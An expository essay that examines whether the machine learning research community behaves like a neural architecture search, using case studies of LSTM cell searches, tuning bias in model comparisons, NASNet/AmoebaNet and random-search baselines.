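# The machine learning research community as a distributed architecture search

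## The claim, and what counts as an architecture search

Neural architecture search is the use of computer programs to design neural networks. Surveys usually present it as the successor to manual design, in which researchers design the networks themselves. Some researchers have described manual design as a search too, in which thousands of people, without coordinating, try variants, publish the ones that score well and copy the ones that last. How far that description holds depends on what counts as an architecture search and on what people do when they design a network.

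### Architectures, hyperparameters, trials and ablations

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that the network learns from examples. The architecture is the part of the design that stays fixed while the weights change. Abreu (2019), in *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks*, defines it as the pattern of connections together with the activation functions, the formulas that turn each unit's summed inputs into an output. For example, adding a shortcut from the second layer to the fourth in a network of five layers, each feeding only the next, produces a different architecture.

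A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or program chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. There is no clear line between hyperparameters and architecture. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) lists the activation function as a typical hyperparameter, while Abreu counts it as architecture. Some authors treat all architecture search as a branch of hyperparameter search. Architectures are usually harder to search because the choices depend on one another. For example, the filter size in layer six matters only if layer six exists and uses filters.

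A trial is one training run done to measure how good a candidate is, for example training the five-layer network at a learning rate of 0.01 and recording its error on unseen photographs. An ablation is a trial in which the researcher removes or changes one part and holds the rest constant, such as deleting the shortcut and retraining to see how much accuracy it added. Training begins from random weights, so two runs of an identical design give different scores. *Lecture 11 Cheat Sheet*, a set of university course notes, recommends adopting a change only if the improvement exceeds the variation between trials and justifies the added complexity.

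### How a program searches

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's 2019 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, splits automated search into three components that later work has kept. The search space is the set of architectures the program can propose. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which to try next. Performance estimation is the method of judging a candidate, either by training it in full or by using an approximation that takes less computation. White and colleagues add that the split fails for "one-shot" methods, which train many overlapping architectures as a single large network, so that choosing and judging happen together.

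White and colleagues also give the problem in symbols. For a search space *A*, the aim is to find

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

Here *a* is an architecture, *w* its weights, and *L* the loss, which measures error on either the training data or a separate validation set. The formula nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary training, which finds the best weights for a given architecture, and the outer one compares architectures by how well they perform once trained. Every step of the outer search therefore requires a training run, unless the program uses a shortcut.

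Evolutionary search is the easiest strategy to follow by hand. In the account of Elsken and colleagues, one loop runs roughly as follows:

1. The program holds a population of networks, each with a score.
2. It picks a parent, commonly by drawing a few networks at random and taking the best of them.
3. It copies the parent with a small mutation: a layer more or fewer, a new shortcut, a different hyperparameter.
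4. It trains the child and measures its performance on validation data.
5. It adds the child to the population. Some versions then discard the worst network and some the oldest, which makes the search less greedy.

Then the loop starts again. Abreu describes an older variant in which the program trains each network from several random starting points and averages the results. Using more starting points makes the score more accurate but slows the search.

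A strategy can be cruder than this and still count. Elsken and colleagues cite a hill-climbing program that found good networks by moving to whichever neighbouring design scored better. They also report a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, in which random sampling reached a test error of about 4% and evolution about 3.5%. An architecture search therefore needs only a space of options, some way of picking from it and a test.

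### The research community on the same loop

A researcher changes a published network, trains the result and compares it with the original on a benchmark, a public dataset with an agreed measure. If the score improves, the researcher writes a paper. Reviewers accept or reject it, and other researchers adopt the design or ignore it. Those who adopt it often download the code and make their next change to it. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) gives the newest explicit version of this picture, with new design choices as variation, benchmark performance as selection, and citation and code reuse as heredity.

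Spiro also tried to measure the likeness. He gathered 935 ablations from 161 papers and looked at the 568 that removed a whole component. Removal hurt performance in 68% of them, made little difference in 19% and helped in 13%. The biological studies he used for comparison put beneficial mutations at between 1 and 6%, and he attributes the higher rate to engineers directing the search. That reading is doubtful because an ablation takes a part out of a finished design, often to show that the part was needed. The results are therefore better evidence of how the parts of finished networks work together than of how people found those networks, and the 13% doesn't estimate how often new ideas work. The figure also depends on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 ablations he gathered by hand were beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted. He also concedes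 that any machine built from modules, such as an airliner, might produce a distribution with the same overall shape.

The comparison becomes more exact if we split a search into four parts and ask whether people or programs do each one. Elsken and colleagues combine two of these parts, proposing and selecting, under "search strategy", but in the research community different people often do them.

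| Part of the search | Evolutionary program | Research community |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the search space | People list the allowed operations and connections in advance | Habit, training, hardware and available code limit what researchers consider, and anyone may widen it |
| Proposing candidates | The program mutates a parent at random | A researcher alters a known design on a hunch, an analogy or a theory |
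| Running trials | The program trains each child | Researchers set up the runs, and computers carry them out |
| Selecting | A score decides | Authors choose what to submit, reviewers what to accept, users what to copy |

Neither column is purely human or purely automatic. White and colleagues note that the best-known search spaces borrow heavily from hand-made networks; NAS-Bench-101, a space of 423,624 small image networks, drew on ResNet and Inception, both designed by people. Like Elsken and colleagues, they warn that this borrowing introduces human bias into the result, because a program can find only the networks its search space includes.

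The two kinds of search differ most in what gets recorded. A program can log every score, including failures, but most of the community's failures go unreported. *Deep learning tuning playbook* (2023), a guide from researchers at Google, criticizes papers for glossing over the process behind their results to tell a cleaner story. The number of trials behind a famous design is therefore usually unknown, which makes the informal search hard to study.

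### From a joke to a description of the field

The idea that researchers are themselves an optimisation procedure began as a pun. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error and makes that change. "Graduate student descent" replaces the calculation with a student who keeps adjusting things. Wiktionary's entry for *graduate student descent* attributes the phrase to the computer scientist David McAllester, who is quoted in a slide deck from December 2011. The entry's earliest quotation is a tweet by Kat Scott from April of that year. Mark Saroufim said in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2021) that he had coined the term in an article, but the 2011 uses are older. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) lists "grad student descent" as a tuning method in which the student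 tests values based on experience, guesswork or earlier results until satisfied or out of time.

In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) made the joke a serious criticism. They describe a form of HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". In their account, a team starts with a baseline or an earlier record-holder, modifies it without a sound hypothesis, follows whatever changes bring marginal gains, and stops at a local optimum, "often a publishable result". The team comes up with an explanation only afterwards. Since failures go unpublished, other teams spend effort rebuilding methods that somebody has already found inadequate. They propose that reviewers judge the hypothesis and the experimental design before anyone runs the experiments. They did not think automation solved the problem. They cite work in which leading search programs did no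 better than random choice, and complain that many papers on automated search lack ablations. They argue from experience in the field and do not count how many papers fit the pattern.

In the same year, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) made much the same comparison in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, without meaning it as a criticism. They liken the whole research effort to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data and so moves in a slightly wrong direction every time. They call each newly proposed architecture "a noisy gradient step" in the space of possible designs. Such a search needs a reliable way to tell whether a new model is better, and they thought the field's way was poor.

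Radosavovic and colleagues drew 100 networks at random from one set of designs and 1,000 from the same set, trained them all and compared the best of each group. The larger group won in 90% of repetitions. Chance alone predicts about 91%, because the best of 1,100 networks drawn from a single distribution has a 1000/1100 probability of being among the 1,000. A reader who saw only the two winners would conclude that the larger group came from a better idea, when it only contained more networks. Radosavovic and colleagues add that papers rarely report how many models their authors tried. To address the problem, they compared whole populations of designs.

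Architecture research resembles gradient descent only loosely. Gradient descent computes a direction for each step, and its noisy steps point the right way on average. Nobody can compute such a direction for improving an architecture, so researchers have to make a change and test it. This is closer to the evolutionary loop, except that researchers choose their changes for reasons.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, distinguishes two approaches that the other two papers blur together. In the "manual AI approach", his name for the prevailing practice, researchers discover building blocks one at a time, such as convolution (a small filter that slides across an image) or skip connections (the shortcuts described above), and some later group must combine them all. He contrasts this with AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the architecture, the learning method and the training environments. He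 argues from the history of computer vision, which moved from hand-written programs to hand-made features with learned classifiers, and then, from about 2012, to systems that learn everything from the pixels. He expected architectures to be learned too, and noted that an architecture found by a search program held the record on the ImageNet photograph benchmark when he wrote.

Yet Clune also asks how long the field will take to find the right variant of each block, which suggests that the field is conducting a search. On that reading, he contrasts two ways of searching, and he argues for the algorithmic one partly on the grounds that it can readily use the growing supply of computing power.

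More recent work reverses the comparison and likens programs to human researchers. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), an automated system generated 1,773 designs. The top 105 relied mostly on proven components and rarely on exotic ones, a pattern that the paper likens to human scientific practice. The evidence is indirect because it comes from counting the components named in each design's stated motivation. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wanted his experiment-running software agents "to emulate a research community" and no longer a lone doctoral student. Critics said he had rediscovered part of automated machine learning. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was far weaker because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. Both sides assumed that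 his system was performing a search, but they disagreed about how good its proposals were.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that the community has been running an architecture search may mean any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest gives little support to the strongest.

The weak claim is that human designs took a great deal of trial and error. *Deep learning tuning playbook* supports it by describing an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in practice. The claim would fail if laboratory records showed that most of the lasting designs came out of theory nearly finished, with few discarded variants. It is also an easy claim to make, since most engineering involves trial and error.

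The middle claim is that one can usefully analyse the community as a search procedure, and to be useful the analysis has to predict something. The experiment with 100 and 1,000 networks suggests two predictions. Teams that run more trials will report better designs even when their ideas are no better, and designs that won on a noisy comparison will lose some of their advantage when others test them elsewhere. Evidence against the claim would be that winners kept their full margin in independent tests, or that the number of trials was unrelated to who won. Another kind would be that researchers adopted architectures for their fame or convenience with little regard to performance, because a search for good architectures has to select for good ones.

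The strong claim is that human and automated design do not differ in kind. Refuting it would require a part of the search that people carry out in a way no program does, such as redrawing the search space halfway through because they have understood why the current one fails. An example based on older programs would be weak evidence if newer ones could do the same. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a guide to architecture design, argues that fully automated machine learning does not exist. A program that tunes hyperparameters has hyperparameters of its own. A second program can tune those, and a third can tune the second's, but somebody must set the top level by hand. If so, every automated search includes some human design, which supports the strong claim. But setting the top level is then a job that only people have done so far, which counts against it.

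## The LSTM cell: a human design checked by automated search

The long short-term memory (LSTM) cell is a building block for recurrent networks, which read a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carry a summary from each step to the next. Two researchers designed it by hand in the 1990s, and it became a standard choice for language, speech and handwriting. After 2017, the transformer, which relates all positions of a text to one another directly, replaced it in most language work. In the years before that, several groups used programs to search for a better cell, and their results show how the human design compares with what an automated search can find.

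### Why the cell adds to its memory

To train a recurrent network, a program sends an error signal backwards through the steps to work out how early inputs contributed to a late mistake. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) began from Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of this signal. Along a path through single units, each step back multiplies the signal by a connection weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. The signal grows exponentially if the product stays above 1 and vanishes if it stays below 1. The logistic sigmoid, a common activation function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 0.25. With a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten steps, so the network learns almost nothing about inputs from ten steps earlier.

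Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then worked out how to keep the factor at exactly 1. The algebra requires a linear unit, and they chose the simplest one, which feeds its own value back to itself with a fixed weight of 1. Its value stays the same until the network adds something to it. This creates a new problem, because the same incoming weight has to let in relevant inputs and keep out irrelevant ones, and the same outgoing weight has to read the memory and shield the rest of the network from it. They therefore added an input gate and an output gate, which multiply whatever passes through them by a value between 0 and 1.

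Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM*, give the equations of the version that became standard. Without some optional connections described below, they are:

$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z y_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t-1} + b_i), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t-1} + b_f), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o y_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

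Here $x_t$ is the input at step *t*, $y_t$ the cell's output and $c_t$ its memory, called the cell state. $W$, $R$ and $b$ are learned numbers, $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The candidate $z_t$ is the new information. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much the rest of the network receives. Because the new memory is a sum, the error signal on the direct path from $c_t$ back to $c_{t-1}$ is only multiplied by $f_t$.

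The 1997 cell had no forget gate, which is equivalent to setting $f_t = 1$. In one of its tests, a network had to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the first. An older training method for recurrent networks succeeded in at most 78% of trials with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten. The LSTM succeeded in every trial with a delay of 100 steps.

In *Learning to Forget* (2000), Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins introduced the forget gate after finding that the memory could grow without limit on a continuous stream with no marked endings. Gers and Schmidhuber later added "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell state, to help with precise timing. In the 1997 design, each gate received the previous values of all the gates, but no later paper kept that feature.

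This history only partly supports the weak claim that human designs took a lot of trial and error. The additive memory came from an equation, and the gates fixed problems the researchers had identified. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did some tinkering around this core. They describe their network layouts as "selected quite arbitrarily", and they left out the output gate or other parts in certain experiments. Published papers rarely record discarded versions, so there may have been more trial and error than the papers show.

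### Ten thousand mutated cells

In 2014 Cho and colleagues proposed a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell state, and one "update" gate $z_t$ does the work of the input and forget gates:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The new output $h_t$ blends the old output with a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. A "reset" gate controls how much of the old output goes into the candidate. The GRU's success raised the question of whether the LSTM needed its many parts. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) wrote an evolutionary program to search for a better architecture.

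The program kept a list of the 100 best cells so far, starting with only the LSTM and the GRU. At each step it either tested a listed cell with more hyperparameter settings or made a mutant of one. It stored every cell as a graph whose nodes were operations. A mutation could replace one activation function with another, turn a multiplication into an addition or subtraction, insert or remove a node, or combine values from earlier in the graph. The program drew the mutation rate at random each time, so some mutants differed from their parents far more than others did.

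A mutant first had to read five symbols and repeat them in order, a task that an LSTM learns in under four minutes. The program discarded it if its accuracy was below 95%, though it could try the same cell again later with another setting. Survivors went on to three tasks: adding and subtracting numbers hidden among stray characters, predicting the next character of artificial XML code, and predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a text collection of about a million words. On each task the program tried 20 hyperparameter settings, and a cell had to reach 90% of the GRU's best accuracy before moving to the next task. The score was

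$$\text{score}(a) = \min_{\text{task}} \frac{\text{best accuracy of } a \text{ on the task}}{\text{best accuracy of the GRU on the task}}$$

so a cell was only as good as its worst result. For example, the published accuracies give the LSTM ratios of about 1.00 on arithmetic, 0.92 on XML and 0.98 on the Penn Treebank, and therefore a score of 0.92.

The program evaluated 10,000 cells. About 1,000 passed the memorisation test, and the program tried each of these with 220 settings on average, bringing the total to 230,000 configurations. The three best cells all resembled the GRU. One of them, MUT1, reached 92.1% on arithmetic, against 89.6% for the GRU and 89.2% for the LSTM. On XML it reached 47.5%, against 46.0% for the GRU and 42.5% for the LSTM. On the Penn Treebank it was slightly behind the GRU.

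That ranking changed when Jozefowicz and colleagues retrained the cells with dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from memorising its data. They had left dropout out of the search because the models that needed it took too much computation. Language models are usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 80 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 80 words. With dropout and 20 million weights, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 81.4 on the Penn Treebank, the GRU 91.7 and MUT1 94.6. MUT1, the search's winner, therefore did clearly worse than the LSTM under the conditions that produced the best language models.

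Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that no cell consistently beat both the LSTM and the GRU, and that a much better one, if it exists, is not trivial to find. They also admitted that their program never moved far from these two starting points. Tuning favoured the LSTM and GRU too, because they were run with every allowed hyperparameter setting. Based on the published ranges, that was 840 to 1,680 settings per task, several times as many as a typical mutant received. The experiment is good evidence that small changes to the LSTM bring little improvement, but weak evidence about designs unlike it.

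### The forgotten bias

The most useful result was a change to the starting value of the forget gate's bias, $b_f$. Before training, the gate's inputs are close to zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the memory and the error signal halve at every step and fall to about a thousandth after ten. Starting $b_f$ at 1 raises the gate to about 0.73, which leaves about 4% after ten steps, and starting it at 2 leaves about 28%. The forget gate had partly reintroduced the decay that the original cell was designed to prevent, and the higher bias reduces it.

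With a bias of 1, the LSTM's accuracy on arithmetic rose to 90.2%, above the GRU's. On the Penn Treebank with dropout, this LSTM had the best perplexity of all the cells, 79.8. Jozefowicz and colleagues write that the bias closes the gap between the LSTM and the GRU, but in their XML results it closed only a little more than half of the gap, raising the LSTM's accuracy to 44.4%.

Gers and colleagues had already recommended the bias in the 2000 paper that introduced the forget gate. Fifteen years later, Jozefowicz and colleagues reported their impression, without surveying anyone, that recent LSTM papers didn't mention it and that many practitioners had never heard of it. If they are right, the community copied the gate but lost the setting that made it work well over long sequences. One likely reason is that the equations look the same whatever value $b_f$ starts from, so anyone who rebuilt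 the cell from a later paper's formulas would miss it. Another is that small random starting values work well on many problems, so the omission often did no visible harm.

Losing the bias setting also distorted later selection, because some of the GRU's apparent advantage came from comparing it with an LSTM that lacked the bias. An automated search with a complete log would have kept the setting. But this program could not have rediscovered it, because neither its mutations nor its hyperparameter ranges included a gate's starting bias. The researchers tested it separately after reading the older paper.

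### Eight variants with equal tuning

Greff and colleagues approached the same question by ablation. They took the standard LSTM with peepholes and made eight variants, each with one change. Five lacked a gate or an activation function. Of the other three, one lacked peepholes, one tied the input and forget gates as $f_t = 1 - i_t$, and one restored the gate-to-gate connections of the 1997 LSTM.

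Greff and colleagues then ran a separate random search over hyperparameters for each of the nine cells on each of three tasks: classifying speech sounds, reading handwriting, and predicting the next chords in Bach chorales. Each search had 200 trials, so the 27 searches required 5,400 training runs and took almost 15 years of processor time. For the main comparison, they used the best 20 trials of each search and tested whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain, correcting for the eight comparisons.

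No variant was significantly better than the standard cell. Removing the forget gate or the output activation function worsened results on all three tasks. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the input activation function worsened results on speech and handwriting but not on music. The importance of a part therefore depends on the task, which may explain why Jozefowicz and colleagues, working on other tasks, had found the output gate the least important of the three gates. Tying the gates together or removing the peepholes made no significant difference on any task.

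The peepholes show how the community's selection can keep a part that does little. Researchers added them for one type of problem and they stayed in the standard design, but a simpler cell did equally well on these tasks. Later work suggests that other parts could be removed too. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, 2018) reports that a cell with only the forget gate and carefully chosen initial biases outperformed the standard LSTM on several benchmarks.

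In Greff and colleagues' runs, the learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test performance on every task. If they had given all nine cells the same learning rate, they might have measured mainly how well each cell happened to suit that rate.

### A searched cell against a retuned LSTM

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched further from the LSTM than the mutation program had. They trained a second network, the controller, to specify a cell one choice at a time. Each cell was a tree of operations, and at every node the controller picked addition or multiplication and one of four activation functions. It also chose where to connect a memory variable, which Zoph and Le included because the LSTM has one. This space held about $6 \times 10^{16}$ cells, and the controller tried 15,000 of them, which took a lot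 of computation.

After each batch of *m* cells, the program adjusted the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where $a_t$ is the controller's *t*-th choice in writing a cell, $R_k$ is the reward for cell *k*, which rises as its perplexity falls, and *b* is a running average of past rewards. The update makes the choices in better-than-average cells more probable and the others less so.

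Zoph and Le trained all candidates with the same hyperparameters. After the search, they took the best cell and ran a grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values, over its learning rate, starting weights, dropout and training schedule. The resulting network had 54 million weights and reached a test perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier result in their table. In their tests on other tasks, the cell beat an LSTM of equal size at predicting characters (1.228 bits per character against 1.243) and slightly improved a translation system built for LSTMs.

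A year later, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, the searched cell and a newer human design, the recurrent highway network, after tuning all three by the same method. They fixed the number of weights and tuned the learning rate, several types of dropout and a few other settings for each model. The main figures for the Penn Treebank are:

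| Cell | Who tuned it | Weights | Layers | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched cell | Zoph and Le | 54 million | not given | 62.4 |
| Searched cell | Melis and colleagues | 24 million | 1 | 59.7 |
| LSTM | Melis and colleagues | 24 million | 1 | 59.5 |
| LSTM | Melis and colleagues | 24 million | 4 | 58.3 |
| Searched cell | Melis and colleagues | 10 million | 1 | 62.7 |
| LSTM | Melis and colleagues | 10 million | 1 | 59.6 |

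Most of the 4.1-point gap between the LSTM (58.3) and the published result for the searched cell (62.4, with more than twice as many weights) has nothing to do with the cell. New tuning alone improved the searched cell by 2.7 points, even in a smaller network. The remaining 1.4 points include the benefit of choosing the number of layers, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM at three depths on this dataset and the searched cell at only one. With one layer each and 24 million weights, the two cells differ by 0.2. That difference is effectively a tie, since retraining with new random seeds shifted results by about 0.4 and Melis and colleagues treat only a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

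The LSTM was ahead in the other comparisons. It led by 3.1 points with 10 million weights, and by 3.9 on Wikitext-2, a text collection about twice the size of the Penn Treebank, with one layer and 24 million weights. On a character-level task drawn from Wikipedia, the LSTM scored 1.30 bits per character and the searched cell scored 1.33 at the larger of two sizes. Melis and colleagues suspect that the search had fitted its cell to the Penn Treebank, but say they would need to test deeper versions of the cell to be sure. These results fit the middle claim's prediction that a design that wins one uncontrolled comparison will lose some of its advantage when others test it elsewhere.

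### How uneven tuning produces false winners

The score that a paper reports for an architecture is the best one its authors found among the settings they tried. If $H_a$ is the set of hyperparameter settings tried for architecture *a*, the reported loss is

$$\hat{L}(a) = \min_{h \in H_a} L(a, h)$$

Suppose two cells are equally good, but a team tries 200 settings for its new cell and copies the old cell's score, the best of five settings, from an earlier paper. The new cell will probably look better, because 200 tries are more likely than five to come close to a cell's best settings. More tries also bring more chances of a lucky run, but the bias would exist even if training had no randomness.

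In the informal search, researchers adjust settings throughout the development of a new design and have less reason to do so for its rivals, so a comparison can favor the new design without any intent to mislead. When Melis and colleagues tuned the recurrent highway network, it improved from 65.4 to 62.2 at the same size, a much smaller gain than the LSTM's. They think this is probably because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly. The best earlier LSTM in their table scored 69.0, apart from one in parallel work by another team, which scored 57.3. Removing one form of dropout from the four-layer LSTM worsened its score by 6.2 points, far more than the differences between well-tuned cells.

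An automated search can mistake good tuning for good architecture at two stages. During the search, fixed hyperparameters favour the cells they suit, so a cell that needed a lower learning rate could lose to a worse one. Afterwards, researchers may tune only the winning cell and take its competitors' scores from the literature, as Zoph and Le did for most of their Penn Treebank comparison. Later searches had the same problem. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) reports a new cell more than 6 perplexity points better than Zoph and Le's and attributes the improvement to the cell's architecture alone. But Melis and colleagues had already improved the score of Zoph and Le's cell by 2.7 points without altering the cell, so a comparison with its original perplexity of 62.4 can't separate the effect of the new architecture from the effect of tuning.

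Researchers continued to get better results from the old cell. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (2019) used a two-layer LSTM with 24 million weights as a baseline because its architecture was not new. The model reached 54.6 on the Penn Treebank, within 2 points of the record, with heavy dropout and a penalty on large weights.

People designed the LSTM cell that won in 2017, but a program found the settings that showed how good it was, so the result was not simply a victory of human design over automated search. Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM with Google Vizier, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and proposes the settings with the largest expected improvement. Tuning the four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials, whereas a grid with five values for each of six settings would need $5^6$, or 15,625 (the paper gives $6^5$, nearly 8,000). Zoph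 and Le had used a program to arrange their cell and a grid that people laid out to tune it.

This mixture of roles gives some support to the strong claim that human and automated design do not differ in kind, but the origin of the additive memory counts against it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived the additive memory from an analysis of why earlier networks failed. Neither of the later programs had to discover it, because Jozefowicz and colleagues started theirs from two cells that already had it, and Zoph and Le wrote a memory variable into their search space by hand.

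## Image networks: people design the space, programs search it

Image-recognition networks have a longer record of hand design than recurrent networks, and later search programs built their candidates from parts that people had already tested. Most of these networks are convolutional, which means they are built from small filters that slide across the image. The standard test is ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the network ranks the correct category first.

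### From AlexNet to ResNet

AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition, was a chain of eight layers, five of them convolutional. Convolution dated from the 1980s. AlexNet differed from earlier work mainly in using a larger network and far more photographs.

VGG (2014) kept the simple chain of layers and varied its depth. Its designers used small 3×3 filters throughout and compared versions with 11 to 19 layers. Inception, from the same year, departed from the simple chain by using modules that each run convolution filters of several sizes side by side and join their outputs.

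ResNet (2015) returned to one regular block, repeated many times, and added a shortcut around each block. If the block computes $F(x)$ from its input $x$, the output is $x + F(x)$. The designers had noticed that very deep networks without shortcuts did worse than shallower ones, even on the training data. With the shortcut, a block only has to learn a correction to its input, and the designers could train networks of 152 layers. The sum also gives the error signal a direct path backwards, much as the LSTM's additive memory does.

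In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) write that AlexNet showed the importance of network and data size, VGG the importance of depth, and ResNet the importance of shortcuts. The evidence for shortcuts is unusually strong. In their 2019 study, Radosavovic and colleagues trained 25,000 random networks with shortcuts and 25,000 with the same blocks but no shortcuts on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. More than 80% of the networks with shortcuts had an error below 8%, compared with about 15% of those without. In this case, the community kept a part that works across thousands of designs rather than only in one well-tuned network.

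### NASNet and AmoebaNet

A Google team that included Zoph and Le, who had earlier searched for recurrent cells, designed the NASNet search space. The program does not design a whole network in this space. It designs two small modules, or cells, one that preserves the image size and one that reduces it. People fix how the cells stack, how many there are and how many filters they use. The program builds each cell as follows:

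1. It starts with the outputs of the two previous cells.
2. It picks two available results, applies an operation to each and adds them to make a new result.
3. It repeats this until it has made five new results.
4. It joins all the results that no later step used, and these form the cell's output.

The operations are convolutions of several sizes, pooling (which takes the average or maximum of each small patch) and the identity, which changes nothing. These parts come from networks designed by hand. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes the cells as "Inception-like", and the additions and skip connections resemble ResNet's. The paper allows eight operations, which gives $8^{10} \times (6!)^2$, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, ways to write one cell, though many are redundant.

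Real and colleagues searched this space with the evolutionary loop described earlier, keeping 100 networks and choosing each parent from 25 drawn at random. Each mutation rerouted one connection or replaced one operation. The program discarded the oldest network, whatever its score, and stopped after training 20,000 networks.

Discarding the oldest networks protects the search against lucky scores. A network that scored well by chance in one training run soon disappears, and its design survives only if its descendants also train well. The research community has no such rule, and as the comparisons of LSTM cells showed, researchers often copy a published score into later tables without retraining the network. A lucky or unlucky result can therefore influence selection for years.

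Real and colleagues claim that their best design, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand designs. Its largest version set an ImageNet record of 83.9%, compared with 81.5% for the best hand-made network in their comparison, but it had 469 million weights, about six times as many. A version closer in size to the hand-made network reached 82.8%, so 1.3 points is a better estimate of the lead. Some of that lead may still come from differences in training, because the hand-made networks' scores were taken from the literature. The claim is also limited to evolution, since a program using reinforcement learning had already found NASNet-A in the same space, and that network reached 82.7%.

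People also did some of the work after the search. The program tested small networks on CIFAR-10, and the researchers then enlarged the winner by hand for ImageNet. They also made a variant, AmoebaNet-D, by continuing the evolutionary trend manually and adjusting the result for training speed. It won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

### How well random choice does

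Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on the same search space with the same code, and the first two beat random search. In other spaces, their advantage nearly disappeared.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, examined the space used by DARTS, a popular search method that blends all the candidate operations at each position and adjusts the blend by gradient descent. The published average test error for DARTS on CIFAR-10 was 2.76%, compared with 3.29% for a random search that tried only 24 architectures.

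Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget close to the one they used to rerun DARTS. One version stopped unpromising training runs early, so it could try more than 700 architectures, and it reached 3.03% test error on CIFAR-10. Another version trained one set of weights for all candidates to share, so it could score thousands of them without training each one separately. It reached 2.85%, and their DARTS rerun reached 2.78%. The difference between these two results is smaller than the typical spread between seeds.

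DARTS probably keeps a small lead over the shared-weight search, which averaged 2.92% error over six repetitions. The shared-weight search's best network also had 4.3 million weights, compared with 3.3 million for DARTS, and Li and Talwalkar had tried five versions of the search's settings. But most of the original gap came from a weak baseline. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none supplied the random seeds needed to reproduce its results exactly.

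Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even simpler baseline. For each of eight search methods, they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same space, using the same training procedure. They measured the relative improvement

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the architectures that the method found and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. Since the baseline is the average random architecture and not the best of many, even a modest search ought to beat it. Across five image datasets, however, the improvement was negative in 13 of the 40 comparisons. It ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%.

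Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Changing the training procedure, with longer training, wider networks and more distortion of the training images, moved accuracy by more than 3 points, while the largest gain from any search method on that dataset was 0.69 points. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the rank correlation between the two results was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order.

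They also replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one that included 11×11 filters. Accuracy fell by only about 0.18 points, so the hand-designed layout around the operations probably accounts for most of the performance.

These results support the view that the search space matters more than the search algorithm, but mainly where people have already narrowed the space. If the worst candidate is within 1.4 points of the best, no algorithm can gain much over picking at random. The NASNet space is far larger and contains more weak networks, which may explain why evolution clearly beat random search there.

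### Randomly wired networks

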